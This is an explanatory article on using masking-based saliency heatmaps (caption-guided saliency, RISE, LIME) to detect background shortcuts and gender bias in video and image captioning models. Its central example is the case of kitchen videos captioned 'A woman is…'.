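# Using saliency heatmaps to find background shortcuts in video classifiers

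## The kitchen videos: what was observed and what is on record

A saliency heatmap is a coloured overlay on an image or video frame that shows how much each region contributed to one output of a computer model. Researchers in computer vision use heatmaps to check what an answer depended on, because a model can give a right answer for a wrong reason. For example, a model that labels a clip "swimming" may depend on the blue of the pool and hardly at all on the swimmer. Researchers call a cue like the blue water a shortcut. It accompanies what the label describes in the videos the model learned from, but isn't part of it, and the model fails on videos where one appears without the other.

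The models here are neural networks, programs with millions of adjustable numbers that a training procedure sets from examples. A classifier is a network that scores every label on a fixed list (for one photograph, say, bird 0.85 and dog 0.1), and a video classifier does this for a clip. Captioning is harder because the model must produce a whole sentence. But it still chooses each word from a list, so we can ask which part of the video a word came from, as we would for a label.

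In a 2018 interview, TechTalks' *Explainable AI*, Boston University computer scientist Kate Saenko described video-captioning networks that had become biased toward context. Her group had trained them on short YouTube videos with captions, and the results were good on the whole. But given a kitchen scene, a network "would often start the sentence as 'A woman is…'". When the group trained a network on science videos, its captions for new videos began "A man is talking…". Some of the captions were wrong, and the group could not tell why, which made it hard to know what to fix.

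Saenko said "often" but gave no figures. The interview doesn't include the number of kitchen clips, the share of them that showed a man, or the rate at which the opening was wrong.

### How the model arrives at a word

*Top-down Visual Saliency Guided by Captions* (Ramanishka, Das and colleagues, 2016), which Saenko co-wrote, describes the kind of captioning model her group was using. The model first takes 26 evenly spaced frames from the clip. An image network already trained to classify photographs turns each frame into a list of 2,048 numbers, the frame's features. Each number measures roughly how strongly some visual pattern is present anywhere in the frame. This step loses the pattern's location because the network averages over positions.

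An encoder then goes through the 26 lists in order and compresses them into one list of fixed length, a summary vector $z$. From there a decoder produces the sentence one word at a time. At each position $t$ it computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary,

$$P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, z),$$

that is, the probability of the next word given the words so far and the summary of the video. It picks the most probable word, feeds that word back in, and moves on to the next position.

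In the kitchen case, the decoder chooses between "woman" and "man" at the second word. After it produces "A", $P(\text{woman} \mid \text{A}, z)$ is higher than $P(\text{man} \mid \text{A}, z)$. The person, the knife and the stove have already been combined into a single vector, so the output doesn't show which of them made "woman" more likely.

Training adjusts the network to make the human-written captions as probable as possible, with no separate reward for finding the person. If most captions of clips with a stove begin "A woman…", then treating the stove as evidence for "woman" makes those captions more probable.

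The human captions define what "gender" means in this case. The saliency paper uses two video collections. MSR-VTT has 10,000 web clips, totaling 41.2 hours, with about 20 captions each, and MSVD has 1,970 clips of around ten seconds and 80,827 captions. Crowd workers wrote the MSR-VTT captions after watching and listening to the clips. "Woman" in a caption is the word a worker chose for somebody on screen, not something the person said about themselves, and workers didn't always choose a gendered word. In a lecture at Berkeley in March 2017, Saenko (2017), in *Attentive Captioning without Attention*, showed five captions of one cooking clip. The five workers had written "a girl", "a child", "children", "people" and "a group of people". When somebody counts a model's "woman" as an error, they are judging it against captions like these.

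### Three explanations of "woman"

Suppose a man is chopping onions and the caption begins "A woman is". There are at least three ways this could have come about.

The model may have used the right part of the video but misidentified the person, because the hair, the apron or a blurred frame produced features that the decoder associates with "woman". Or it may have produced the word from the pots and pans, with almost no contribution from the person. Or the video may have had little effect, because captions often begin with "A woman" and a decoder that has learned this could begin that way for almost any clip.

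In the TechTalks interview, Saenko wonders whether the model misread the person or relied on the pots and pans. In the saliency paper, Ramanishka and colleagues instead ask whether the model recognised the woman in a video or produced "A woman" merely because it was a likely way to start a sentence. Their example caption is presumably correct, so the person-based explanation there is recognition rather than misreading. Neither source covers all three possibilities (the person, the pots and pans, and the likely sentence opening), so a retelling based on only one source will tend to leave one out.

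A heatmap for the word "woman" should distinguish between these three explanations. Caption-guided saliency makes one by feeding the network one small piece of the video at a time and measuring how probable the word remains. RISE, a later method from Saenko's group, covers up random parts of an image instead. If the model misread the person, the heat should be on the person's face, hair or clothes, and not on the stove. If the model relied on the pots and pans, the heat should be on the kitchen objects and not on the person. If the caption's opening was a stock phrase, the map should be flat, because "woman" would be about equally probable whichever piece of the video the network saw.

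A flat map is easy to misread because heatmap software usually stretches the scores so that the highest is red and the lowest blue. On a nearly flat map, some patch of wall will then turn red because of a tiny difference. Ramanishka and colleagues found this with words like "a" and "is", which seemed to have concentrated saliency only because of the rescaling. For "woman", one would therefore want to see the raw probabilities before trusting a hot spot anywhere in the frame.

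The strict version of the stock-phrase explanation, in which the decoder opens with "A woman" regardless of the video, also fits poorly with what Saenko reported. Captions for science clips began with "A man", so some information about the kind of video was reaching the decoder.

The words "A woman" need not have come from the picture, however. *Multimodal Video Description* (Ramanishka, Das and colleagues, 2016) describes another captioning model that the group built in the same period. Besides frames and sound, this model received the clip's topic, one of 20 category labels that come with MSR-VTT. The group also made an "expert" model for each category by training the general model further on only that category's captions. A cooking expert could learn from the cooking captions alone to open with "A woman", and then do so for every clip labelled "cooking", whether or not the clip showed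 pans.

Some of their results suggest how well a model can caption a video from its topic label alone. A version given only the label, with no frames or sound, scored 0.228 on METEOR, which measures how well a caption's words match those of the human captions. A version given image features instead of the label scored 0.269, not a huge improvement considering that it had access to the video. The gap was much wider on CIDEr, which gives more credit for uncommon words: 0.236 with the label and 0.400 with image features. A plausible reading is that the label provides phrases that many captions in a category share, such as the opening "A woman is", and the frames provide the details specific to each video.

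The network that Saenko says her team trained on science videos sounds a lot like one of these experts, though she doesn't say so in the interview. If it was one, a heatmap over the frames could not have located the cause of "A man is talking", because the cause would have been in the captions the expert learned from, not in any region of the clip. The same would be true of the kitchen captions if a cooking expert produced them.

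### Who paid for the heatmaps

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), part of the US Department of Defense, funded Saenko's work on explanation. It launched its Explainable Artificial Intelligence programme in 2016. According to Boston University's *Making Artificial Intelligence Intelligible*, DARPA awarded $7.55 million to Saenko and Trevor Darrell of the University of California, Berkeley, of which $800,000 went to Saenko's lab.

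Dave Gunning, who managed the programme, explained its purpose in another interview, TechTalks' *Inside DARPA’s effort to create explainable artificial intelligence*. The programme had chosen intelligence analysis as a testbed. Analysts in that field review large volumes of video and other material, using software that picks out items for them. One analyst told Gunning that she had to put her name on any recommendation she passed on. She would get the blame if the software had picked badly, yet it gave her no reasons she could check. Saenko had a similar problem with her captions, though less was at stake.

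Eleven of the programme's twelve teams built explanation methods. The twelfth, a group of psychologists in Florida, reviewed research on how people understand explanations and advised the others. Some teams altered the networks to make them easier to interpret, or paired them with simpler models. Others changed a network's inputs and observed how its output changed, without examining its internals. RISE, which came under the Berkeley team, took this approach. For the first evaluation, each team was to test whether people could predict the system's behaviour better with explanations than without them, which is a more demanding test than whether a heatmap looks convincing.

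### What Saenko's group published

The link between cooking and "woman" was initially something for a captioning model to exploit, not a warning about bias. A slide in Saenko's March 2017 lecture, headed "Factor Language Model", pairs "Science" with the words "man" and "talking", and "Cooking" with "woman" and "cooking". It comes just before the slides on the expert models. People describe different topics in different words, so a separate model for each topic should write better captions. This approach raised the score on CIDEr, the usual measure, from 0.442 to 0.465.

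In her July workshop talk *Why Did You Say That?*, Saenko (2017) shows the same pairs directly after a slide with the question of why the network produced its caption. She then turns to heatmaps, with the example caption "A woman is cutting a piece of meat".

This meat-cutting clip is the nearest thing to a published kitchen heatmap. The opening figure of the saliency paper shows a separate map of the clip for each main word of the caption, including "woman". A conference poster by Ramanishka, Das and colleagues (2017), also titled *Top-Down Visual Saliency Guided by Captions*, uses the clip as its motivating example and repeats the question of whether the model recognised a woman or just used a likely opening for the caption.

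The meat-cutting clip still isn't the case from the interview. The paper's wording implies that the clip shows a woman, so the caption would be right, whereas Saenko's difficulty was with captions that were wrong. The researchers also don't return to their question about "woman". The paper's text discusses other maps in some detail, but neither it nor the poster describes where the map for "woman" falls in this clip. Neither describes a heatmap for a kitchen clip in which a man was captioned as a woman, and the text of Saenko's slides doesn't mention one.

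The idea that the case was solved comes from the last sentence of the 2018 interview, where the journalist writes that Saenko "can now see for herself" why her tool was mislabelling people in the kitchen videos. Earlier in the article, Saenko herself talks about not knowing why. The journalist doesn't report whether a heatmap highlighted the pans, the person or nothing in particular. The article's opening is also stronger than Saenko's quotes. The journalist writes that algorithms tended to "identify" kitchen workers as women, while Saenko speaks only of how sentences began. It is quite possible that she ran a heatmap on those clips and got a clear answer, but no such result appears in the interview or the work from 2016 and 2017.

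The Boston University article describes a hypothetical network that learned to answer "woman" whenever there was a kitchen. Saenko introduces the example with "Let's say", so the passage does not report a finding. She uses it to show that people judging explanations might reject a heatmap on the kitchen as a bad explanation even when it was accurate.

The pots and pans could still be the explanation, and there are similar captions elsewhere. A University of Toronto results page shows five captions that a still-image captioner produced for a photo with tags such as wok, ladle and oven. Four describe a woman cooking, and the fifth describes a man "stirring a kitchen with cheese on a coffee table". There may well have been a woman in the photo, in which case the four captions are very weak evidence.

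Heatmaps for gendered words do exist for photographs. *Women also Snowboard* (Hendricks, Burns, Saenko, Darrell and colleagues, 2018) argues that a model should choose between "man" and "woman" based on the person, not on cues such as a kitchen. Its opening figure overlays heatmaps for the gender word on two pictures, neither of which is of a kitchen. An ordinary captioning model wrongly described one as "A man sitting at a desk with a laptop computer", and the other was taken on a tennis court.

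The clearest video example from Saenko's group involves a verb. A later figure in the saliency paper shows a clip of somebody skiing, which the model captioned "a woman is skating on the snow". In the published heatmap, the regions that mattered most for "skating" were patches of snow in the background, with little weight on the skier. Ramanishka and colleagues suggest only that this could explain the mistake, and the example is a single clip.

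## What makes a background cue a shortcut

Whether a background cue is a shortcut depends on which label the model was predicting and what people meant that label to describe. Snow is a reasonable clue that somebody is skiing, and pans that somebody is cooking, so a heatmap that highlights the background doesn't necessarily reveal a shortcut.

### Shortcuts, spurious correlations and confounders

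*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule, a way of getting from an input to an answer, that does well on standard tests but fails on data that differ systematically from the training data, where the intended rule would still work. Shortcuts do well on standard tests because researchers usually split their data at random into training and test parts, so any strong pattern in the training part will also be in the test part.

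Shortcut learning differs from overfitting and is harder to notice, because the model still gets a good score on the usual test. An overfitted model relies on peculiarities of its training examples and does badly on held-out data.

Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate this with a small network trained to distinguish stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. At least three rules would have worked: classifying by shape, location, or number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the training pictures indicated that shape was the intended rule, and the network learned location. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout but dropped to random guessing once location no longer matched the category.

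"Shortcut" can also mean the cue itself, like the blue of the pool in the swimming clip.

A spurious correlation is the statistical link that a shortcut exploits. For the kitchen, it is the fact that "woman" is a more common label among videos with pans than among videos in general,

$$P(\text{woman} \mid \text{pans}) > P(\text{woman}),$$

although pans are no part of what makes "woman" the right word. "Spurious" doesn't mean that the link is a fluke. Cows really do spend a lot of time on grass, and a classifier can learn to recognise cows by the grass for exactly that reason. The link just isn't what the label is about, and it may not hold elsewhere, for example on a beach.

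A confounder is a third factor that influences both the cue and the label, and so makes them occur together. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others. The token is the cue, and the hospital is the confounder because it affects both which token appears and how likely the patient is to have pneumonia.

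The type of video is a better candidate for a confounder than the pans, which are in the same position as the token. It would be a confounder if, for example, home-cooking channels tend to show both pans and a woman. There may also be no confounder. If somebody collects cooking clips through a search engine that ranks clips of women higher for "cooking", that selection is enough to create the link.

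### When context is legitimate

One way to tell legitimate context from a shortcut is to imagine changing only the cue and check whether the correct label changes. For example, if we replaced a man's pan and stove with a paint bucket and a workbench while he kept stirring, he would no longer be cooking, but he would still be a man. The pan is therefore legitimate context for the label "cooking", but a classifier that uses it to predict "woman" is relying on a shortcut.

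Context can be very useful when it is legitimate. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of cooking, which helps a model predict a spatula because cooks commonly use one.

A pan can still become a shortcut for "cooking". A model that outputs "cooking" whenever a pan is visible will mislabel a video of someone washing one up. Geirhos and colleagues describe a similar mistake, in which standard networks classify a picture of a cat with the texture of elephant skin as an elephant. Texture is part of what an elephant looks like, but the networks rely on it alone and ignore the shape.

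Whether a background cue is a shortcut depends on what people want from the model. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder". If the aim were only to guess the most probable word, using the pans would be fine. But Hendricks and colleagues wanted the choice between "man" and "woman" to depend on the person, which makes the pans a shortcut.

An apron is as poor a reason for "woman" as the pan, because caption writers would still call a bearded man in an apron a man. This is true even though the apron is on the person, which makes "background" seem the wrong word for it. Hair and dresses are harder to classify. The crowd workers who choose the word presumably go by hair and clothes to some extent, so these cues are partly what the label is based on. There is probably no sharp line between them and the apron.

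A tennis racket in someone's hand is excellent evidence for the label "playing tennis". It is a shortcut for the label "man", and a classifier could easily learn it from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs in which Zhao and colleagues found that rackets appear disproportionately with men. A racket doesn't help distinguish "serve" from "forehand" because it appears in both.

How well snow identifies skiing depends on the other labels in the list. If a classifier has to choose between skiing, swimming and cooking, snow identifies nearly every skiing clip, so training does little to make the model learn about skis. If the list also includes "snowboarding" and "shovelling snow", snow is no longer enough to identify skiing. A model can reasonably use snow to narrow the options to winter activities, but it is taking a shortcut if it uses snow to choose among them. The skier whom Saenko's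 captioning model described as "skating" would be an example, if the heatmap correctly showed that the word depended mostly on the snow.

### Why training rewards the shortcut

Suppose a model trains on 100 kitchen videos, of which 90 show a woman and 10 show a man. Because some people are blurred or have their backs turned, the view of the person alone gives the right answer 80% of the time, for women and men alike. It therefore gives the right answer for 72 of the videos of women and 8 of the videos of men, and the wrong answer for the other 18 and 2.

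| | Person looks like a woman to the model | Person looks like a man to the model |
|---|---|---|
| 90 women | 72 | 18 |
| 10 men | 2 | 8 |

A model that always outputs "woman" is right 90 times and wrong about all 10 men. A model that bases its output on the person is right only 80 times, so the first model has higher accuracy even though it ignores the person.

Combining the two kinds of evidence doesn't rescue the men. Before considering the person, the odds of "woman" to "man" in this kitchen are 9:1. Now suppose that the person looks like a man. This happens with 20% of women and 80% of men, so the evidence counts 1:4 for "woman". Bayes' rule says to multiply the odds:

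$$\frac{9}{1} \times \frac{1}{4} = \frac{9}{4}.$$

"Woman" is still the better guess, with a probability of about 69%, so even a model that uses both cues perfectly will output "woman" for all 100 videos.

With 70 women and 30 men, the odds that a person who looks like a man is a woman become 7/3 × 1/4 = 7/12, so that person gets the word "man". Going by the person's appearance is now right for 80 of the 100 people, while always saying "woman" is right for 70.

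Under these assumptions, the kitchen overrides the person whenever the share of women in the data is higher than the accuracy of judging from the person alone. A clearer view of the person can therefore help as much as more balanced data. If that accuracy were 95%, the odds of "woman" against "man" in the original kitchen would be 9/1 × 1/19 = 9/19, and the caption would be "man". So the same pans might decide the caption for a small, blurred cook but not for one in close-up.

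Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss rather than counting right answers. This loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the correct word. Giving "woman" a probability of 0.9 in every kitchen video produces a loss of 0.33. Using only the person produces 0.50, and using both produces 0.25, so training rewards attention to the person as well as the kitchen. In the combined model, the person's appearance moves the probability of "woman" in a kitchen video between 69% and 97%, which is never enough to change the word. A heatmap could therefore correctly mark the person as influential even though the model would have chosen "woman" for anybody in that kitchen.

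Real networks may do worse than this ideal combination. According to Geirhos and colleagues, the cross-entropy loss encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor, and standard optimisation methods also favour simple functions. A network's architecture also affects what it can learn. For instance, a convolutional network, the usual kind for images, could not have learned the location rule for stars and moons.

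Collecting more videos from the same sources wouldn't help, since 9,000 women in 10,000 videos is the same proportion as 90 in 100. A randomly held-out test set with the same 9:1 mix wouldn't reveal the problem either. On a test set with 50 women and 50 men, the "always woman" model would get 50 right and the model that relies on the person would get 80.

### Bias amplification

In the invented kitchen example, 90% of the people are women, but the model outputs "woman" 100% of the time. Researchers call it bias amplification when a model's predictions are more lopsided than its training data.

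Zhao and colleagues measured it on photographs. Their main dataset, imSitu, labels each photo with an activity and with who or what fills each role in it, such as the "agent" who does the cooking. They kept the 212 activities that people typically perform, which left about 60,000 photos. Their model took features from an image network and scored the activity and its roles jointly. For each activity they computed a bias score,

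$$b(\text{cooking}, \text{woman}) = \frac{c(\text{cooking}, \text{woman})}{c(\text{cooking}, \text{woman}) + c(\text{cooking}, \text{man})},$$

where $c$ is the number of photos with that combination of labels. They did this once with the human labels on the training photos and once with the model's predictions for new photos. For cooking, the score rose from 0.66 to 0.84. Put differently, men were 33% of the cooks in the training set and 16% in the predictions.

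In their abstract, Zhao and colleagues describe this as cooking being "over 33% more likely" to involve women, with the disparity rising to 68%. These figures seem to be the gaps between women's and men's shares (66 minus 33, and 84 minus 16), so 68% is not the proportion of women.

For each activity or object, they took the gender that appeared with it more often in the training data and measured how much that gender's share rose in the predictions. The average rise was 0.050 for activities in imSitu and 0.036 for objects in COCO. For strongly skewed activities and objects, those with a training score above 0.7, it was 0.072 and 0.081. The invented example suggests roughly this pattern, since a model gains more from following a stronger skew. Knives, forks and spoons were among the COCO objects that became more strongly associated with women.

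Cooking is an unusually bad case, though. Its rise of 0.18 is more than three times the average, and fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification.

It's also not clear that pans caused the rise. The model linked activities to nouns directly, so "woman" could have come from the label "cooking" rather than from anything in the kitchen. The 84% also covers only the photos that the model labelled as cooking, so it leaves out any man at a stove whose photo got another activity label. This could matter a lot, because the model got both the activity and a role's noun right only about 24% of the time.

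Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022), in *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning*, also criticize the measure because it doesn't account for COCO having 2.25 times as many men as women. An object that appears with men 60% of the time counts as biased toward men. But men are about 69% of the people in the dataset, so the object is more associated with women than average.

Hirota and colleagues also think one should consider the whole caption, because captions can use the right gender word and still describe men and women in stereotyped ways. They blank out the gendered words and train a second classifier to guess the person's gender from the remaining words. If it guesses more accurately and confidently from the model's captions than from human ones, the model has amplified the bias. By this measure, even Equalizer, which Hendricks and colleagues designed to reduce gender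 bias, amplified it.

Zhao and colleagues propose adjusting the predictions until the gender ratio for each activity is close to the ratio in the training data. On new imSitu photos, this reduced the average amplification by 40.5% with almost no loss of accuracy. For cooking, it raised the share of men only from 16% to 20%.

This kind of correction doesn't make a model rely on the person. In the invented kitchen, we could restore the 90:10 ratio by changing "woman" to "man" in ten of the 26 videos where the person looks like a man. But only eight of those 26 people are men, so on average about three of the ten changes would be correct, and most of the men would still have the wrong label.

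### How much of a photo is informative about gender

*Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (Meister, Zhao et al., 2022) examines where cues to gender occur in images. It defines a "gender artifact" as any visual cue that correlates with the gender label, that a classifier can learn, and that people can interpret. This category is broader than shortcuts because it includes the person's own appearance, as well as background cues that a given model may never use.

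They trained a standard image network to predict "male" or "female" on COCO and on a second photo collection, OpenImages. They object to automatic gender recognition in practice and used the classifier only to probe the data. For COCO, they took the labels from the captions, requiring a gendered word in two of a photo's five captions and discarding photos whose captions mentioned both genders. They then altered the photos in various ways, such as covering the person with a black box, and trained and tested a new classifier on each altered version.

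Their metric is the AUC (area under the curve), the percentage of the time that the classifier gives a randomly drawn photo labelled "female" a higher "female" score than a randomly drawn photo labelled "male". Guessing gets 50. A dash in the table marks results that they give only for COCO.

| What the classifier received | COCO | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photo | 93.4 | 81.1 |
| Person only, on black | 92.7 | – |
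| Background, with the person's outline filled in black | 79.6 | – |
| Background, with a black box over the person | 70.8 | 63.1 |
| White silhouette of the person, on black | 74.8 | – |
| White box in place of the person, on black | 58.0 | 62.2 |
| List of the objects in the photo, no image | 75.4 | 63.3 |
| Average colour of the photo | 58.0 | 59.1 |

The central result is that the classifier scored 70.8, much better than chance, when a box hid the person's face, hair and clothes. Some of this may come from the box itself, since its size and position alone are enough to score 58.0. In COCO, people labelled "female" fill 18% of the photo on average, and people labelled "male" fill 13%. In OpenImages the box seems to account for most of the score, since adding the background only raises it from 62.2 to 63.1. The gap was larger when Meister and colleagues reversed the colours, 58.7 against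 63.5, but the evidence that backgrounds are informative is still much stronger in COCO.

Meister and colleagues trained a new classifier each time, so the scores measure what a model *could* learn from each part of a photo, not what a model trained on whole photos uses. Removing the background from COCO photos lowers the score by less than one point, from 93.4 to 92.7. When the person is clearly visible, the background seems to add very little on average. They also observe that when the person is visible, the classifier is more confident about unstereotypical photos, such as a woman playing tennis. This fits the arithmetic of the invented kitchen, where a reliable enough view of the person outweighs the pans.

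The list of objects is closest to the pots and pans. In COCO, the most useful objects for predicting "male" included skateboards, ties and snowboards, and those for "female" included hair driers, handbags and teddy bears. Ties and handbags, like the apron, are often on the person, so a high score for the object list is not only evidence about backgrounds. No single object was essential. With ten objects chosen at random from COCO's 80, the classifier still scored 58.0, and with thirty it scored 66.8.

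The OpenImages list is stranger, with tiaras and cupboards among the top ten objects for "male" and shotguns and goats among the top ten for "female". Some of these objects are probably rare and their positions mostly noise. In any case, one shouldn't read much into an individual object's place on the list.

Meister and colleagues also made class activation maps, a type of heatmap computed from a network's internal activity. In some photos, the region that mattered for "female" was an oven or a bed, and for "male" it was a skateboard or a motorcycle. In others, it was the person. The oven example is probably the closest to the kitchen story, but it comes from a photograph rather than a video, and the network's only task was to predict gender. Meister and colleagues show a handful of examples and don't report how often the maps highlighted an object, so we can't tell from the maps how common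 such cases are.

About 69% of the people in COCO are men, so Meister and colleagues repeated the tests with equal numbers of men and women. The scores barely changed, with the score for boxed photos going from 70.7 to 69.4, which makes the background result harder to dismiss as an accident. Equal totals can still leave individual scenes unbalanced. If we added 80 men in workshops to the invented kitchen data, it would have 90 men and 90 women, but the kitchens would still have nine women for every man.

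The boxed classifier scored 60.7 when trained on COCO and tested on OpenImages, so part of what it had learned carried over to a different dataset. This complicates the definition by Geirhos and colleagues, because a shortcut can still work on new data that contain the same correlation. The test data have to break that correlation, for example by including many men in kitchens.

### Should we try to remove the cues?

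Meister and colleagues conclude that attempts to remove gender artifacts from these datasets are "largely infeasible". Covering the person leaves the background visible, and removing the informative parts of the background would also remove details a model needs for other tasks, such as recognising objects.

One case study examined an existing method that trains a network to erase whatever reveals gender in a photo. Of the pixels the method erased, 76.8% were in the background and 23.2% were on the person. It removed about a fifth of all background pixels, and the objects it affected most often included giraffes, trains and elephants.

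If people fill roughly 13% to 18% of a photo, erasing pixels at random would put about 82% to 87% of the erased pixels in the background, which is more than the method's 76.8%. This suggests that the method did target the person to some degree, although the comparison is rough because a photo can contain several people. The loss of a fifth of the background is stronger evidence for the paper's claim than the 76.8%.

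The conclusion also depends on how much one is trying to remove. An AUC of 58 from average colour is a real but weak correlation, and very little other evidence would be needed to outweigh it. *Women Wearing Lipstick* (Sabir and Padró, 2023) reports that only gender-specific objects, such as lipstick, have a strong gender bias in image captioning. The paper measures the association differently, and its result is compatible with weak cues being everywhere. But if it is right, there may be a manageable number of cues strong enough to cause much trouble. Geirhos and colleagues mention that altering training data has worked against specific shortcuts, such as the reliance on texture. Blocking the link between kitchens and "woman" is much easier than removing all information about gender from a dataset.

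A model can also stop depending on a cue that is still present. In the invented kitchen, a better view of the person would be enough for the model to get most of the men right, even with every pan left in place. Meister and colleagues say that an artifact in the data may never affect a particular model, and isn't necessarily harmful if it does. Whether a cue is acceptable depends on the task, and the pan is an acceptable cue for "cooking".

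They recommend that developers take gender into account explicitly instead of trying to hide it from the model, and report results separately for each group. The "always woman" model's overall accuracy of 90% would then split into 100% for women and 0% for men. Separate scores would make the failure obvious, but they wouldn't show whether the pans, the apron or a stock opening phrase caused it.

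## Heatmaps made by hiding parts of the video

The obvious way to test whether the pans caused the model to output the word "woman" is to hide them and run the model again. Researchers call this masking, and repeating it across the whole picture produces a heatmap. Both methods from Saenko's group, caption-guided saliency and RISE, work this way.

### An invented clip with two regions

Suppose a clip shows a man cooking, and a captioning model gives "woman" a probability of 0.90 as the second word of its caption. To keep the arithmetic short, treat the clip as having only two regions, the pans and the person. Each region can be shown or hidden, so there are four versions of the clip to try.

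| What the model receives | Probability of "woman" |
|---|---|
| Pans and person | 0.90 |
| Pans only | 0.85 |
| Person only | 0.40 |
| Neither | 0.35 |

Hiding the person lowers the probability by 0.05 and hiding the pans lowers it by 0.50, so this model depends mostly on the pans. The probability is still 0.35 with both hidden because the decoder has to produce some second word and relies on word patterns it learned in training.

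It is easy to try every version of an image when only two regions can be hidden, but a single photograph divided into a 7 × 7 grid has 49 regions and about 560 trillion versions. Masking methods differ mainly in which versions they try and how they combine the results.

### Caption-guided saliency

Ramanishka and colleagues mask features instead of pixels. To score one of the 26 frames, they delete the feature lists of the other 25 and run the encoder and decoder on the remaining list. They feed the decoder the original caption up to the word of interest, then record the probability it assigns to that word.

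They call the probabilities from the whole video $p$ and those from the single piece $q$, and compare them with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the information lost when one distribution stands in for another:

$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p(k) \log \frac{p(k)}{q(k)},$$

where $k$ runs over the vocabulary. For a heatmap of one word $w$, they treat that word as certain, so $p(w) = 1$ and all the other terms vanish. This leaves

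$$\text{Loss}(w) = \log \frac{1}{q(w)}.$$

The loss is 0 if the model predicts the word with certainty from the piece alone, and it grows as $q(w)$ falls. The sign is then flipped so that more useful pieces score higher, and the scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For a phrase such as "a small boy", the losses of its words are added before rescaling.

In the invented clip, the loss is $\log(1/0.85) = 0.16$ for the pans and $\log(1/0.40) = 0.92$ for the person. Scaling turns these into 1 and 0, so the pans are red and the person is blue, which is correct for this model.

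To make a map within a frame, they use the grid of features that the image network computes before averaging over positions, and give the encoder the features from one position at a time. With $m$ frames and $r$ positions, the model has to run $m + r \times m$ times, or 1,690 times for 26 frames and a grid of 64 positions. The runs are independent, so a computer can save time by doing them as one batch. But the features at each position also draw on a wide area around it, so in a real clip, the features at a position on the pans could carry some information about the man holding them.

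The method also works with captions that the model didn't write. One could replace "woman" with "man" and make a second map to see whether any part of the clip supports the correct word.

Ramanishka and colleagues trained captioning models on the MSVD and MSR-VTT video collections, but they measured the heatmaps' accuracy only on photographs. They used Flickr30k Entities, in which people have drawn a box around whatever each noun phrase in a caption refers to. In the "pointing game", a heatmap counts as a hit if its hottest point falls inside the box.

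| Share of hits | Heatmap | Always the centre | Random point |
|---|---|---|---|
| All noun phrases | 0.501 | 0.492 | 0.268 |
| People | 0.601 | 0.647 | 0.318 |
| Clothing | 0.360 | 0.397 | 0.151 |
| Animals | 0.690 | 0.599 | 0.240 |

The heatmaps barely beat a rule that always points to the centre of the photo. For people, the category that matters for "woman", they did worse than the rule, probably because photographers tend to put people in the middle. They did better on a measure of how much heat falls inside the box, averaging 0.473 against 0.325 for a completely even map. For people, the scores were 0.570 and 0.410.

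These scores are hard to interpret in a search for shortcuts. If a model predicts "woman" from the pans, an accurate heatmap should highlight the pans rather than the box around the person. A low score could therefore mean either that the heatmap is inaccurate or that the model relies on the background.

### RISE

Caption-guided saliency tests pieces of one fixed size, one at a time, so it can miss evidence that works only in combination. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) instead keeps many pieces at once. It makes each mask from a 7 × 7 grid, keeping each cell with a probability of one half and blacking out the rest. It then enlarges the mask to the size of the photo with soft edges and shifts it by a random amount, so that the cell boundaries don't always fall in the same places. The paper used 4,000 masks per photo for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50, both standard image classifiers.

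The score of a pixel $\lambda$ is a weighted average of the masks:

$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{s_1 m_1(\lambda) + s_2 m_2(\lambda) + \dots + s_N m_N(\lambda)}{pN}.$$

$N$ is the number of masks, and $s_i$ is the model's score for the label on the photo with mask $i$ applied. $m_i(\lambda)$ is 1 if mask $i$ keeps pixel $\lambda$ and 0 if it hides it, and $p$ is the average share of pixels kept, here one half. Apart from the masks' soft edges, the formula gives the model's average score over the masks that left the pixel visible, and *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes it the same way.

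The grid is coarse because hiding scattered single pixels can change a network's output far more than their content warrants, and because larger cells leave far fewer combinations to sample.

For a captioning model, $s_i$ is the probability of the next word given the sentence so far, so RISE can make a map for a single word such as "woman". Petsiuk and colleagues made separate maps for "horse" and "carriage" in a photo captioned "A horse and carriage on a city street". Their example of a sheep photo in which ResNet50 also predicted a cow is more useful for finding mistakes. The map for "cow" highlighted a black sheep, and they suggest that the training photos contained too few black sheep.

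In the invented clip, the pans score 0.875, the average of 0.90 with the person visible and 0.85 with the person hidden. The person scores 0.65, the average of 0.90 with the pans visible and 0.40 with the pans hidden. The order is right, but 0.65 makes the person seem more important than they are, because half of the masks that keep the person also keep the pans, which raises the person's score. A region with no effect would score 0.625, the average of all four versions.

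*BOREx* (Kikuchi, Uchida and colleagues, 2022) uses a corrected score that subtracts the average over the masks that hide the region. The corrected score is 0.875 − 0.375 = 0.50 for the pans and 0.65 − 0.60 = 0.05 for the person. These are the two effects you can read from the table.

### LIME and one-at-a-time masking

An older method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), arrives at the same numbers by a different route. Gaya-Morey, Buades-Rubio and colleagues (2024), in *REVEX*, describe how it works for images. LIME divides the picture into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours, and hides about half of them at random. After many repetitions, it fits a simple model, usually a linear formula, that predicts the classifier's score from which patches were visible. The weights in the formula become the heatmap. For the invented clip, the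 formula is

$$P(\text{woman}) = 0.35 + 0.50 \times \text{pans} + 0.05 \times \text{person},$$

where each region counts as 1 if it is visible and 0 if it isn't.

The formula fits perfectly because the invented numbers are additive. Real networks can respond to combinations, such as a pan next to an apron. A linear formula would divide the credit between the two without showing that both were necessary.

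The simplest option is to hide one region at a time and record how far the score drops. This works in the invented clip, but it would fail if the clip contained two sets of pans and either was enough for the classifier to predict "woman". Hiding either set would then leave the score unchanged because the other would still be visible, so both would look irrelevant. Kikuchi and colleagues found this problem with a photo of several goldfish, where hiding any one fish had almost no effect on the label.

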